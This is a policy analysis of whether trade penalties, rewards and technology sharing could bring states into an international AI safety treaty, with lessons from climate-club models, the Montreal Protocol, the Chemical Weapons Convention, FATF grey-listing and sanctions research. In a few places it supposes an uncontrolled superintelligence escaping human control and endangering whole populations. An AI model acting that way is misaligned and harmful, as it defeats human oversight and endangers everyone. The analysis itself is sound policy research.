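With $15 billion at stake, the state stays out when members buy 30% of its exports and joins when they buy 70%. With $100 billion at stake, it stays out even if all its customers join. For it to join, members that bought 70% of its exports would have to impose a penalty costing almost half the value of that trade.

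Even the 10% loss in the example is harsh. Nordhaus's 4% tariff cost the United States $15.6 billion a year, less than 1% of the roughly $2 trillion it exported at the time. A tariff usually costs a country much less than the trade it covers because exporters can cut their prices, find other buyers or sell more at home. Members would probably need very high tariffs or outright bans to cause a 10% loss.

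The state's third option is to sign and cheat. Suppose members buy 70% of its exports. Compared with before the regime, the state loses $12 billion a year if it complies, $21 billion if members catch it cheating, and nothing if it cheats undetected. It would comply only if it expected members to catch cheating at least roughly 60% of the time. Heavier penalties would lower the detection rate needed, but they could also deter honest states from joining if inspectors sometimes accused the wrong country.

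### Tipping points

In the example, the state decides to join once members buy 40% of its exports. If they currently buy 35% and a neighbour that buys another 10% joins the regime, the state will want to join too. Its entry then raises the penalty for every outsider that sells to it. Membership can therefore grow slowly until a few more states join and prompt a series of others to follow.

In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, when the European Union and the United States founded the club with a carbon price of $53, the first countries to join included Canada and Turkey, which trade heavily with them. Japan and Mexico joined several rounds later, then China, and finally Australia and India. Most of the later members would not have joined the original club, but they joined once far more of their customers belonged to it.

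*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, makes a similar prediction for AI. If the United States and China adopted an agreement that restricted trade with outsiders, other states would have a strong incentive to sign. The two countries are such large customers that many states might pass their tipping points at once.

The process can also reverse if a large buyer leaves, because the penalty for staying outside shrinks and some remaining members may then do better by leaving too. Grabisch and colleagues found that charging countries for leaving can produce larger stable coalitions. MIRI's draft treaty similarly sets conditions for departing members.

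As a regime grows, staying out can become more tempting as well as more costly. In the climate models, a larger club burns less fuel, which makes fuel cheaper for outsiders. In AI, each developer that accepts limits leaves one fewer competitor for those that don't. The last state with a frontier developer still outside the regime would face the largest trade penalty, but it might also have the most to gain from refusing to join. So a tipping point among ordinary trading countries doesn't guarantee that the leading AI powers will follow.

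### Where AI differs from carbon

Refusing to cut emissions saves a country some money on energy, but refusing to limit AI might give it a decisive military or economic advantage that it wouldn't have to share with its rivals. Bourany's model shows that trade penalties have a limit, while a government may see no limit to what it could gain by refusing. The $100 billion column in the table shows a mild version of this problem.

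The benefits of cooperation also build up differently for AI than for climate. Each tonne of carbon that a country avoids emitting does about the same good, whoever else is polluting, so a club of countries that produce most of the world's emissions achieves most of the benefit. If the danger from AI is that someone builds a superintelligence nobody can control, one state outside the rules may be enough to cause the disaster. Restraint by the other states would still delay the danger and reduce the number of chances for an accident, but it might not provide much lasting safety.

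Nordhaus's model leaves out dangers whose damage becomes unlimited beyond some threshold. He noted that many different combinations of countries could keep the world below such a threshold, and that these clubs might survive one country leaving but not several moving in and out. An AI treaty with a participation target based on members' GDP could meet that target without including any state able to build the most dangerous models.

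When one state's refusal would ruin the result for everyone, cooperation can become easier as well as harder, because the state that refuses also loses and so cannot free-ride. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. In a stag hunt, verification and reassurance can achieve more than penalties, because the main obstacle is fear that the other side won't keep its word.

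Timing is the other large difference. Nordhaus's model covers a single period, and a country that stays out pays the tariff for as long as it refuses to join. In the example, a penalty of $21 billion a year would cost the state $63 billion over three years. If its government expected to build a decisive capability by then, and to be strong enough afterwards to make the members lift the penalty, it would count only that $63 billion as the penalty for staying out. Penalties therefore have to cause large losses early. A chip ban has an advantage over a tariff because it can also delay the breakthrough.

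The expectation of winning the AI race also weakens promises. *Agreements Have a Clock* suggests that regular renewal could make AI restraint easier to agree on, because states that expect to keep dealing with each other have more reason to cooperate. But a government that expects to win the race outright may not care about the next renewal.

### If the danger is shared

All this assumes that a state would gain by racing. If a government thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would also kill its own people, it should put a much lower value on what it gives up by joining.

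A small change in a government's estimate of the risk can do more to make joining worthwhile than any increase in membership. Suppose the $100 billion a year at stake for the state in the example is its gain if all goes well, and the $3 billion covers rewards alone, so that the danger isn't counted twice. If the government also believes that racing adds a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost it $500 billion, its expected gain falls to $40 billion. That is still more than the $33 billion it would get from joining a regime that included all its customers. If it puts the chance at 15%, the expected gain is only $10 billion, and the state would join even if members took just 30% of its exports.

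*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simple model of two rival blocs that can either keep an agreement or restart the race. The agreement is more stable if breaking it first only slightly improves a bloc's chance of winning. It is also more stable if the agreement greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe, because a bloc that leaves then gives up more of its own security.

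But if the government thinks its rival will race anyway, its own restraint would remove only part of the danger, and it would face the rest from a weaker position. Fear of AI can therefore give a state reason to join an agreement that includes its main rival, but little reason to join one that doesn't.

Growing danger doesn't always bring countries together in the climate models either. In *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2026) modelled a world that warms until it risks sudden, lasting damage. Their stable coalition shrank as the temperature rose. India left in about 2046, when warming reached 2°C and the sudden damage first became possible, and a group of other Asian countries left after the damage occurred. Members were making larger and larger cuts, so a country that left could emit much more than if it had stayed, and still benefit from the others' cuts.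 Leaving for that reason makes less sense for a leading AI power, which could hardly count on others to keep it safe from its own models. Smaller states are more likely to do it, because their leaders may reasonably think their own decision won't affect the risk.

### Rewards against penalties

A dollar of reward and a dollar of avoided penalty count the same in the joining rule, but they affect the regime differently. Cai and colleagues compared rewards and penalties in their climate model. In one version, sharing technology and investing together made members more productive and raised their economic benefits by up to 0.6%. In another, outsiders suffered a penalty at the same rate.

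Penalties and rewards produced coalitions of similar size. Penalties attracted slightly more members and reduced emissions further, especially around the time of the sudden damage, while rewards left the world considerably better off in total. The penalty rate needed to keep every region in the coalition was higher than the reward rate, and the gap widened as the world warmed. Using both gave the largest coalition, the lowest emissions and the highest total payoff.

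These results favour rewards partly because the model's gains from membership are not taken from anyone, whereas its penalties destroy income. An AI regime would have to take its rewards from somewhere. If members gave a new state computing time, their own researchers would have less. Penalties usually harm the members that impose them too. When Cai and colleagues made members bear half of the losses they imposed on outsiders, penalties did less to enlarge the coalition and emissions rose.

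Bargaining over rewards can also split a coalition. Nordhaus gives an example in which three countries gain 300 units by cooperating and need a majority to approve any division. They might start with 100 each, but two of them could then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could make one of them a better offer, and the bargaining could continue without end. He therefore excluded payments between members, while accepting that very poor countries might need easier terms. An AI regime could limit the problem by publishing one schedule of benefits for all joiners, with extra help for countries below a certain income. But it would then be less able to make a special offer to the holdout that mattered most.

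*International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that shared resources and technology could attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. These states have less to gain from AI that they would have to give up, so a modest reward is more likely to persuade them. The same offer would do little to persuade a state that believed it could win the race.

Any reward that continues for years also depends on the next government keeping the promise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that a 2023 American order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, but that the requirement disappeared after a change of administration. A state that gave up its own AI programme in return for annual shipments of chips would risk a similar reversal.

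### Sharing technology in return for restraint

In their preliminary draft *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) looked for a reward that would lead both sides to keep a deal that no one enforces. Their model has two states, a leader and a laggard, racing to develop transformative AI. Research brings immediate benefits but can cause accidents that harm both states. The first state to develop transformative AI gains a lasting advantage, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

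Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends for good and both return to pursuing their own interests, which often means a race. The laggard gets useful technology without paying to develop it, the leader is sure of reaching the breakthrough first, and both face fewer accidents.

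Cash payments can fail where sharing technology works. If the leader pays the laggard every year to stay out of the race, the gap widens until the laggard can no longer catch up, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal at the start or break it while it can still catch up. A single large payment is no better, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, and the leader keeps its promise because of that threat.

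This complicates Belfield's plan to reward states with chips. Exporters would like a reward they could withdraw, such as computing time in a data centre they control. The recipient would have more confidence in chips on its own soil, since nobody could switch them off if relations worsened. The regime would have to find a compromise between the two.

Under some conditions, the deal works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, both sides cooperate when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share anything. Higher stakes can make a deal easier, because a leader with more to lose will concede more to avoid a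 close race. In the same example, if defeat is made less harmful, there is no gap at which both sides cooperate.

Even when the leader couldn't see whether the laggard was doing hidden research, Stafford and Trager found cases in which the laggard had no incentive to cheat, such as when the breakthrough was far off or accidents were likely or very harmful. In other cases the laggard would have cheated, so the leader wouldn't have offered a deal.

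The model's main weakness is that it requires a laggard that is a serious potential competitor but is willing to lose the race. China seems unlikely to accept losing, if Goldstein and Salib are right that it will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Middle powers fit the model better, but many of them may be so far behind that the leader has no need to offer them anything in return for restraint.

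Stafford and Trager's draft uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty as its real-world case. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Many objected to the first American and Soviet version because it gave them nothing in return, and the superpowers added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology before the UN General Assembly approved the text in June 1968. But Stafford and Trager also cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. The problem is worse for AI, because a state could use the same chips and much of the same software for medical research or for training a forbidden model.

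## Have trade bans and blacklists brought states into other regimes?

No group of states has yet run a climate club like Nordhaus's. But several treaties restrict trade with non-members, and some international bodies audit countries' laws and leave banks or foreign regulators to act on the results. Their history shows how governments responded to such pressure, although they were usually under other pressures too.

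### What the broad studies find

The broadest study of treaties is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), led by the legal scholar Steven Hoffman. According to his account for Democracy Without Borders, his team searched 11 databases, found 224 studies that measured what a treaty had achieved, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that only trade and finance treaties consistently did what their drafters intended. Treaties in the other five policy areas they studied (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security) had no measurable effect overall. In those five areas, they compared four ways of making governments comply: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement, which here means penalties such as financial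 sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was linked to better results. This is discouraging for texts like the Paris Call, which rely on disclosure and shared evaluations.

The result for trade treaties is limited evidence that trade bans would help a safety treaty. Trager and colleagues cite it to show that agreements with "a trade component" are much more likely to work, but Hoffman's team classified treaties by subject, and a treaty about tariffs is quite different from a safety treaty that uses a trade ban to punish outsiders. Tariff deals are also easier to enforce, because each side has given up something the other wants and can take its own concession back. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this kind of reciprocity with disarmament, where every state has an interest in all the others keeping their promises and independent inspection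 matters more. AI safety looks closer to disarmament, because a government can't usefully answer a rival's untested model by releasing an untested model of its own.

The finding on enforcement has weaknesses too. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, in which case the good behaviour attributed to the penalties would have happened anyway. The team also converted every result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. And the study measured whether treaties achieved their aims, which doesn't show whether penalties brought in new members.

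In *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, Morin, Laurens and colleagues (2025) counted the trade rules in 647 environmental agreements and the countries that joined each one after it took effect. After controlling for each agreement's length and age, they found that each extra type of trade restriction was associated with about 15% more late joiners. They found no such link for rules that made trade easier.

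Part of the link between trade restrictions and new members seems to come from the size of the founders' markets. When Morin and colleagues controlled for the founders' combined GDP, the link shrank by nearly 40% and was only weakly significant. Agreements that offered funding or technical help also attracted more members, while those with formal compliance procedures did not. The study can't show that the restrictions caused countries to join, and it counts many kinds of restriction, including some that apply to both members and outsiders.

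One of its examples does show the mechanism clearly. Members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member countries. The ships' owners lost sales and pressed those countries' governments to join. Belize, Honduras, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Sierra Leone reformed their fisheries and joined.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chemicals such as CFCs, which manufacturers then used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays and to clean circuit boards. CFCs do the same damage wherever they escape, so a few large countries outside the treaty could have cancelled out the cuts made by its members.

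The treaty therefore included non-party trade provisions. These restrict members' trade with outsiders unless the outsiders meet the treaty's requirements, according to *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) by SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment organisation. UNEP's *Article 4*, the original text of the clause, sets out three stages. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from outsiders within a year of the treaty taking effect. They then had to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those too. Finally, they had to decide whether they could also ban imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as electronics.

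A state that had not signed could avoid the import bans if it supplied data showing that it was obeying the limits and a meeting of the members confirmed this. An AI regime could copy this clause for a state whose parliament would never ratify a treaty.

The first ban began in January 1990. In 1993, members stopped exporting the main chemicals to outsiders, and a ban on imports of refrigerators, car air conditioners, fire extinguishers and other listed products came fully into force. Until that year, a country could subtract the CFCs it exported to outsiders from its own consumption total. From then on, those exports counted as its own consumption, which gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers' governments to join.

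South Korea is the best evidence that the bans worked. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how Korea could have stayed out of the treaty. It produced 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% a year later, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of switching to other chemicals were far higher than the aid it could expect. But the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets, and Korea, which had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, joined in 1992.

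The members dropped the part of the threat that most concerned electronics, a ban on goods made with CFCs, after their expert panel reported in 1993 that detecting CFCs in these goods would be very expensive at best, and impossible where manufacturers had used them only as cleaning solvents. Korea had joined a year earlier, when it still had to assume that the ban might happen. A vague threat from two large customers was enough to make a government join, at least when that government couldn't be sure the threat was empty.

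The threat of trade bans was not enough to bring India and China into the Montreal Protocol. Few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990, although the treaty had included the trade clause since 1987. India and China said they would join only if richer countries helped to pay. In London in 1990, the members agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million to allow for India and China joining. Participation then rose quickly, and by 1997 the treaty had 163 parties. With so few markets left outside the treaty, the trade bans gave almost every remaining country a reason to join.

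The terms were also generous. Developing countries had ten more years than rich ones to make their cuts, so Korea, China and India could protect their trade at once by joining and cut consumption later. All three had joined by 1994. That year, Korea's consumption of the main chemicals was 15% above its 1986 level, China's had almost doubled and India's had almost tripled, all within the rules.

The main rival explanation is that CFCs were easy to give up. DuPont, the largest American producer, announced in 1986 that substitutes could be on the market within about five years, given the right incentives. Industry had warned that there were no affordable alternatives, but many companies switched sooner and more cheaply than expected. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* calls the treaty a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers, who could profit from selling the replacements. It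 contrasts this with methyl bromide, a pesticide used on strawberries and tomatoes, which had no such profitable replacement and which governments phased out much more slowly under the same treaty.

Nobody has cleanly separated these causes. The OECD judged it impossible to say how much each one contributed, and Morin and colleagues acknowledge a 2003 study by Beron and others that disputes whether the trade clauses made joining more attractive at all. The order of events suggests that the bans alone were enough to bring in a trading country like Korea, but not large developing countries with big home markets. The fund brought in India and China, and once they joined, the bans put much more pressure on everyone else.

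Even under this successful treaty, governments were slow to ratify amendments. Members have amended the treaty several times to add chemicals, and UNEP's current text treats a state that hasn't accepted the limits on a chemical as a non-member for trade in that chemical. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023) found in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* that rich countries still took an average of 4.4 years to ratify the 1990 amendment, and developing countries took 7.8. The last country didn't ratify it until 2012.

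The bans have done less to stop cheating by members. Lundberg and colleagues note that no party had been suspended by 2022, although there is evidence that China increased its production of one banned CFC in breach of its commitments. Scientists discovered this by measuring the gas in the air at monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, but a secret AI training run leaves no such trace for other countries to measure.

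### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy their stocks. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules according to their military and commercial uses. Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals, which have few peaceful uses, with non-members, and since 2000 they have not been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them either. They may export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members only if the buyer's government certifies that the chemicals are for peaceful use. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, still tells companies that some sales to non-members may be illegal or need a licence.

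The Chemical Weapons Convention's drafters wanted to press hostile states to join, but the United States stood to lose the most trade in 1997. It had signed in 1993 but not ratified. The treaty took effect automatically 180 days after the 65th ratification, so it was clear in advance that the United States would be outside it from 29 April 1997 unless the Senate acted.

*Industry, business support CWC*, a briefing by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, cites a Chemical Manufacturers Association estimate that $500–600 million a year in two-way trade was at risk. The group was campaigning for ratification and the association wanted it too, so neither had a reason to choose a low figure. Another of the group's briefings, *Industry strongly supports CWC*, gives $600 million in sales. Either amount was about 1% of the industry's exports, which the association's president,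 Fred Webber, put at $60 billion in a letter quoted in *Business backs the CWC*.

The threatened loss was small, but joining the treaty to avoid it would also have placed little burden on American companies. The White House expected the treaty to cover fewer than 2,000 of them, and over 90% of those would have to do little more than fill in a two-page form each year. Only about 140 were likely to face routine inspections. Opponents warned of burdens on small businesses, but the main small-business federation said it didn't expect its members to be affected.

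Webber testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 15 April. Nine days later the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, as the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records, and the United States became the 75th country to ratify. The treaty received seven more votes than the required two-thirds of senators voting. The industry's support could have won those seven votes, but nobody can show that it did.

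Security probably explains most of the votes better than the trade restrictions do. The United States had already decided to destroy its own chemical weapons, so it gave up very little by ratifying. The Los Angeles Times' *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism* argued that the convention was America's only way to get Russia's stockpile destroyed and start inspections there. According to the same article, American negotiators wanted the treaty mainly for security, and the chemical industry worked closely with them to protect its interests. The trade restrictions gave this powerful industry a reason to support a treaty whose costs it had already helped keep low.

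Trade bans had much less effect on governments that wanted chemical weapons. In April 1997, the National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* named Iran, Syria, North Korea and Libya as dangerous countries that had not joined, and doubted that Russia would ratify. Russia and Iran both ratified later that year. Libya joined in 2004 as part of a wider deal to end its isolation. Syria stayed out until 2013, when the United States threatened air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. International investigators later found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again after Syria joined.

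North Korea and Egypt have never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. Egypt has long tied its position to Israel's nuclear weapons. None of these governments seems to have thought access to a few industrial chemicals was worth changing its defence policy.

### The Basel Convention

Under the Basel Convention of 1989, members may trade hazardous waste with each other under certain conditions but may not trade it with non-members. The United States signed in 1990, and the Senate gave its consent in 1992. But Congress never passed the laws needed to carry out the treaty, so the United States is still not a member.

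Article 11 creates a large exception to the ban. It lets a member trade waste with an outsider if the two have a separate agreement that protects the environment about as well as the convention does. The United States has such agreements with Canada and Mexico, its main partners in this trade, and with other rich countries through the OECD. It also disposes of most of its hazardous waste at home. American waste companies could therefore keep most of their business without ratification, so they had little reason to lobby Congress for it.

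The members have since brought more trade under the rules, including many kinds of plastic waste in 2021 and all electronic waste in 2025. Some American exporters have lost customers in developing countries as a result, but the position in Congress hasn't changed. A rival explanation is that Congress neglected a treaty that few voters had heard of. The two explanations are compatible, since a costlier ban would have been harder to neglect.

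The Montreal Protocol and the Basel Convention both exempt some outsiders. Montreal's members decide together whether an outsider is following the rules, whereas a single Basel member can negotiate its own exception. If an AI regime copied Basel, a holdout with a large market could sign separate agreements with its most important partners and ignore the rest.

### The grey list for money laundering

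The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It can't fine a country or block its trade. Its assessors examine each country's laws and, as Trager and colleagues point out, whether the authorities carry them out. A country that does badly usually gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't, FATF may put it on the grey list and agree a plan of reforms with its government. FATF removes the country from the list after inspectors have visited and confirmed the changes. It keeps a separate blacklist for the worst cases and asks governments to impose stricter measures on those countries.

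Most of the damage comes from banks. Banks can face enormous fines for handling criminal money, especially in the United States, so they become more careful with customers in a listed country. They may ask for more documents, delay payments or close the accounts they hold for that country's banks. Governments don't have to decide on each penalty, so free-riding is less of a problem.

Researchers disagree about how much money listed countries lose. Kida and Paetzold's IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) used a sample of 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. That is a large effect, though a fall in inflows isn't the same as a fall in income. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) looked at the effect of blacklisting on international bank lending and found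 no general decline. The results may differ partly because the studies covered different countries and flows. Countries also tend to be listed when they are already badly governed, which could frighten investors without any list.

The evidence on new laws is stronger. Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime in the way FATF required, and that pressure from financial markets helped explain this. FATF grey-listed Pakistan, for example, in June 2018. In 2020 its parliament passed more than a dozen related laws, and its courts jailed Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, whom earlier governments had repeatedly detained and released. FATF took Pakistan off the list in October 2022. But the list wasn't the only pressure, because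 Pakistan was also borrowing from the IMF, whose 2019 loan programme included progress on FATF's demands.

Critics complain that many of these reforms are passed into law but not enforced, and FATF's own figures partly support them. In 2022 it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that most still did poorly at preventing money laundering in practice. Training investigators and winning cases takes years, even when a law can be passed in a week. FATF has graded results as well as laws since 2013 because it had seen this problem, and Pakistan had to show prosecutions as well as statutes.

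Human rights treaties have a worse form of the same weakness. Poirier and Hoffman found that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour and worse human rights practices. They suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they break them. An AI regime that certified countries for having a safety law and a regulator would invite governments to join in the same way. Auditors would need to ask how many models the regulator had tested and whether it had ever delayed a release.

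The blacklist has been much less successful. North Korea and Iran have been on it for years without meeting FATF's demands. Both were already under heavy sanctions, so a warning to banks could add little pressure.

### Aviation safety

Airlines face a similar system with a more direct penalty. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each government supervises its airlines, but it can't ground them. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. If a government's supervision falls short of ICAO standards, the FAA can bar that country's airlines, but it usually moves the country to Category 2 instead. The country's airlines may then continue their existing flights to the United States but can't add routes, and American airlines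 can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

The FAA downgraded India's aviation safety rating in January 2014. The Indian government hired dozens of additional inspectors, and the FAA restored the top rating in April 2015. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021. Its airlines couldn't expand in the United States, their most important foreign market, while their American competitors could keep adding flights between the two countries. Mexico's Congress amended the aviation law in 2023, and the FAA restored the rating that September.

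Thailand shows how much a state's response depends on the business at stake. In June 2015 ICAO publicly flagged a serious safety concern about Thailand's aviation authority. Japan and South Korea, both important markets for Thai airlines, had already begun to block new flights by them. Thailand reorganised its regulator, and ICAO lifted the flag in October 2017. The FAA downgraded Thailand in December 2015, just after Thai Airways had ended its last American route, and Thailand didn't regain its American rating until April 2025. Thailand treated ICAO's assessment as much more urgent, most likely because that one hurt its airlines' business straight away.

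These governments had other reasons to act. Their own citizens fly on the planes, a crash would be a political disaster, and the FAA gave Mexico technical help. No government wanted unsafe airlines, so the dispute was about money and attention. Hiring a few dozen inspectors also cost far less than losing the business from a closed route.

Other countries may also copy a penalty that one regulator imposes. Trager and colleagues describe how Britain stopped flights to the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015, after an airliner from there crashed in Sinai. China and the European Union tie foreign crew licences to ICAO's standards, so a government that ignored those standards would have trouble in several large markets at once. Ports can likewise detain or turn away ships from countries that fail to meet international standards.

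### Which of these features AI shares

The answer depends on what the regime requires. The table separates a regime that requires testing and licensing, as Trager and colleagues proposed, from one that halts development of more capable models, as MIRI proposed.

| Feature that helped | Main example | Testing and licensing | A halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good substitute for what members give up | CFCs | Largely, since tested models can do most of the same work | No |
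| Low compliance cost | Chemicals, aviation | Probably, if tests are quick | No |
| An industry that gains from joining | Chemicals, tuna | For developers with many foreign customers | Chiefly companies outside frontier AI |
| Goods that customs officers can identify | Refrigerators | Chips yes, goods made with AI mostly no | The same |
| Private companies that enforce the rules | Banks | Only if the law makes them liable | The same |

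An AI testing regime has a fair chance of repeating the American experience with chemical weapons. Suppose the European Union, Japan and Britain barred AI services from countries without safety tests. An American developer that already tested its models would lose foreign customers because its government had not joined, and its cheapest solution would be to lobby Washington to join. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Paris Call, so they might well lobby for this. Companies that expected the tests to delay them by months would lobby against joining. Developers that give their models away would have fewer foreign sales to protect, so this pressure would be weaker on some Chinese companies.

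A fixed starting date would help, as it did in the Senate in 1997. Governments can put off joining a regime that is still under negotiation, but they have a harder time explaining to an industry why its exports will stop on a particular day.

The Montreal Protocol's members gave up on tracing CFCs in electronics, and the ban proposed by Trager and colleagues on goods with AI anywhere in their supply chain would probably be abandoned too. The Korean case suggests the ban could still have some value as a threat, but only until somebody checks whether it would work.

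*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Members of the Montreal Protocol had a selfish reason to enforce their trade bans, because the bans also stopped CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty and undercutting producers in member countries. A ban on untested AI services would similarly protect members' developers, but a chip ban would not.

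A list of countries with weak AI oversight would be easy to try, and Trager and colleagues partly modelled their certificates on FATF. But banks react to FATF's grey list because they fear fines. Cloud providers, insurers and investors have no comparable reason to avoid a country that supervises its AI developers badly. The regime's members would first have to give them one, perhaps by making a cloud provider liable for harm done by a model it hosted for an uncertified developer.

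The Montreal Protocol's grace periods would be harder to copy in an AI regime. India could keep increasing its CFC use for years after joining because its share of world consumption was small. An AI regime could give as much time to a country without a frontier developer, but it could hardly give China or the United States ten years to comply. A response as slow as the ratification of the Montreal amendments might come after the models the regime was meant to prevent had already been built.

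A halt has few of the advantages in the table. Leading AI states would have to give up something they want and can't replace, so they are more like Egypt or North Korea than like South Korea in 1992. Losing a narrow category of trade didn't bring Egypt or North Korea into the chemical weapons treaty. Governments have faced the same problem with states that wanted nuclear weapons, and have usually responded with much broader sanctions.

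## When do economic sanctions change a government's policy?

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, travel or aid that one government, the sender, places on another, the target, to make it change a policy. Researchers have recorded well over a thousand cases since 1945. Estimates of the success rate range from about 4% to 56%, depending mainly on how researchers define success and whether they count threatened sanctions.

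### Four counts of success

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) found that sanctions succeeded in 70 of 204 observations, or 34%. They drew the observations from 174 cases between 1914 and 2000, splitting some that had several targets or phases. They scored each observation from one to four on how far the sender got what it wanted, and from one to four on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted nine or more as a success, so the sender had to achieve at least part of its goal and the sanctions had to make at least a modest contribution.

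*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997) re-examined the 115 cases in an earlier edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which had counted 40 successes. To count a case as a success, Pape required that the target concede a significant part of the demands, that the sanctions or the threat of them come first, and that no other explanation be more credible. Only five of the 40 met this standard. Of the other 35, he attributed 18 to military force, including foreign-backed coups, found no meaningful concession in eight, reclassified six as commercial disputes and judged three impossible to call. Even after he removed 30 cases that he thought didn't belong in the dataset, the success rate was only 6%.

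Pape judges sanctions harshly in some cases. He credits Britain and France's retreat from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, while most historians give more weight to the run on the pound, which the United States refused to help stop. But he is right that the earlier edition gave sanctions too much credit. It counted the end of white rule in Rhodesia as a sanctions success, although the government there was also losing a guerrilla war.

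Baldwin, a political scientist, thought the two sides were asking different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions could work without force, and Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions had helped. The success rate of an AI safety regime that ruled out force and relied on trade penalties alone should therefore be closer to Pape's. Pape also leaves out embargoes meant only to weaken a rival, because the target cannot end them by conceding, so his rate does not apply to a chip ban that would continue whatever the target did.

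*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) covers a broader set of 1,412 cases. These include 567 threats that the sender never carried out, and almost half of the 1,412 are purely trade disputes. The target gave in, fully or partly, in 27% of all cases and in 38% of those with a known outcome. Adding negotiated settlements raises these figures to 41% and 56%.

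The newest collection, the fourth release of the Global Sanctions Data Base, covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 and excludes threats (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*). Its coders use public documents and the sender's own announcements to decide how each case ended (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024, *Economic Sanctions*). The most common objective is defending human rights, with 455 cases. About 40% of those ended in total or partial success, 5% in a settlement and 15% in failure, and in the remaining 40% the sanctions are still in force.

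By that measure, two-thirds of the finished human rights cases succeeded. That share is probably too high, because a government that wants to drop an old sanction has good reason to say it worked. The count also leaves out unfinished cases, which include many stalemates.

| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 observations, 1914–2000 | Goal at least partly met, with at least a modest contribution from sanctions | 34% |
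| Pape | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | Significant concession with no more credible explanation | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412 cases, 1945–2005, including threats | Target gives in fully or partly | 27%, or 38% of known outcomes |
| Felbermayr and colleagues | 455 human rights cases, 1950–2023 | Total or partial success by the sender's account | About 40%, or two-thirds of finished cases |

### The successes that nobody counts

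Suppose a government values a policy at $5 billion, and another state threatens sanctions that would cost it $8 billion. If the government believes the threat, it should give way immediately, because if it waits it will suffer some of the damage and probably lose the policy anyway. A government that values the same policy at $20 billion will refuse. The state making the threat must then back down or impose sanctions on a government that has already decided it can bear them. Sanctions are therefore mostly imposed on the governments least likely to yield.

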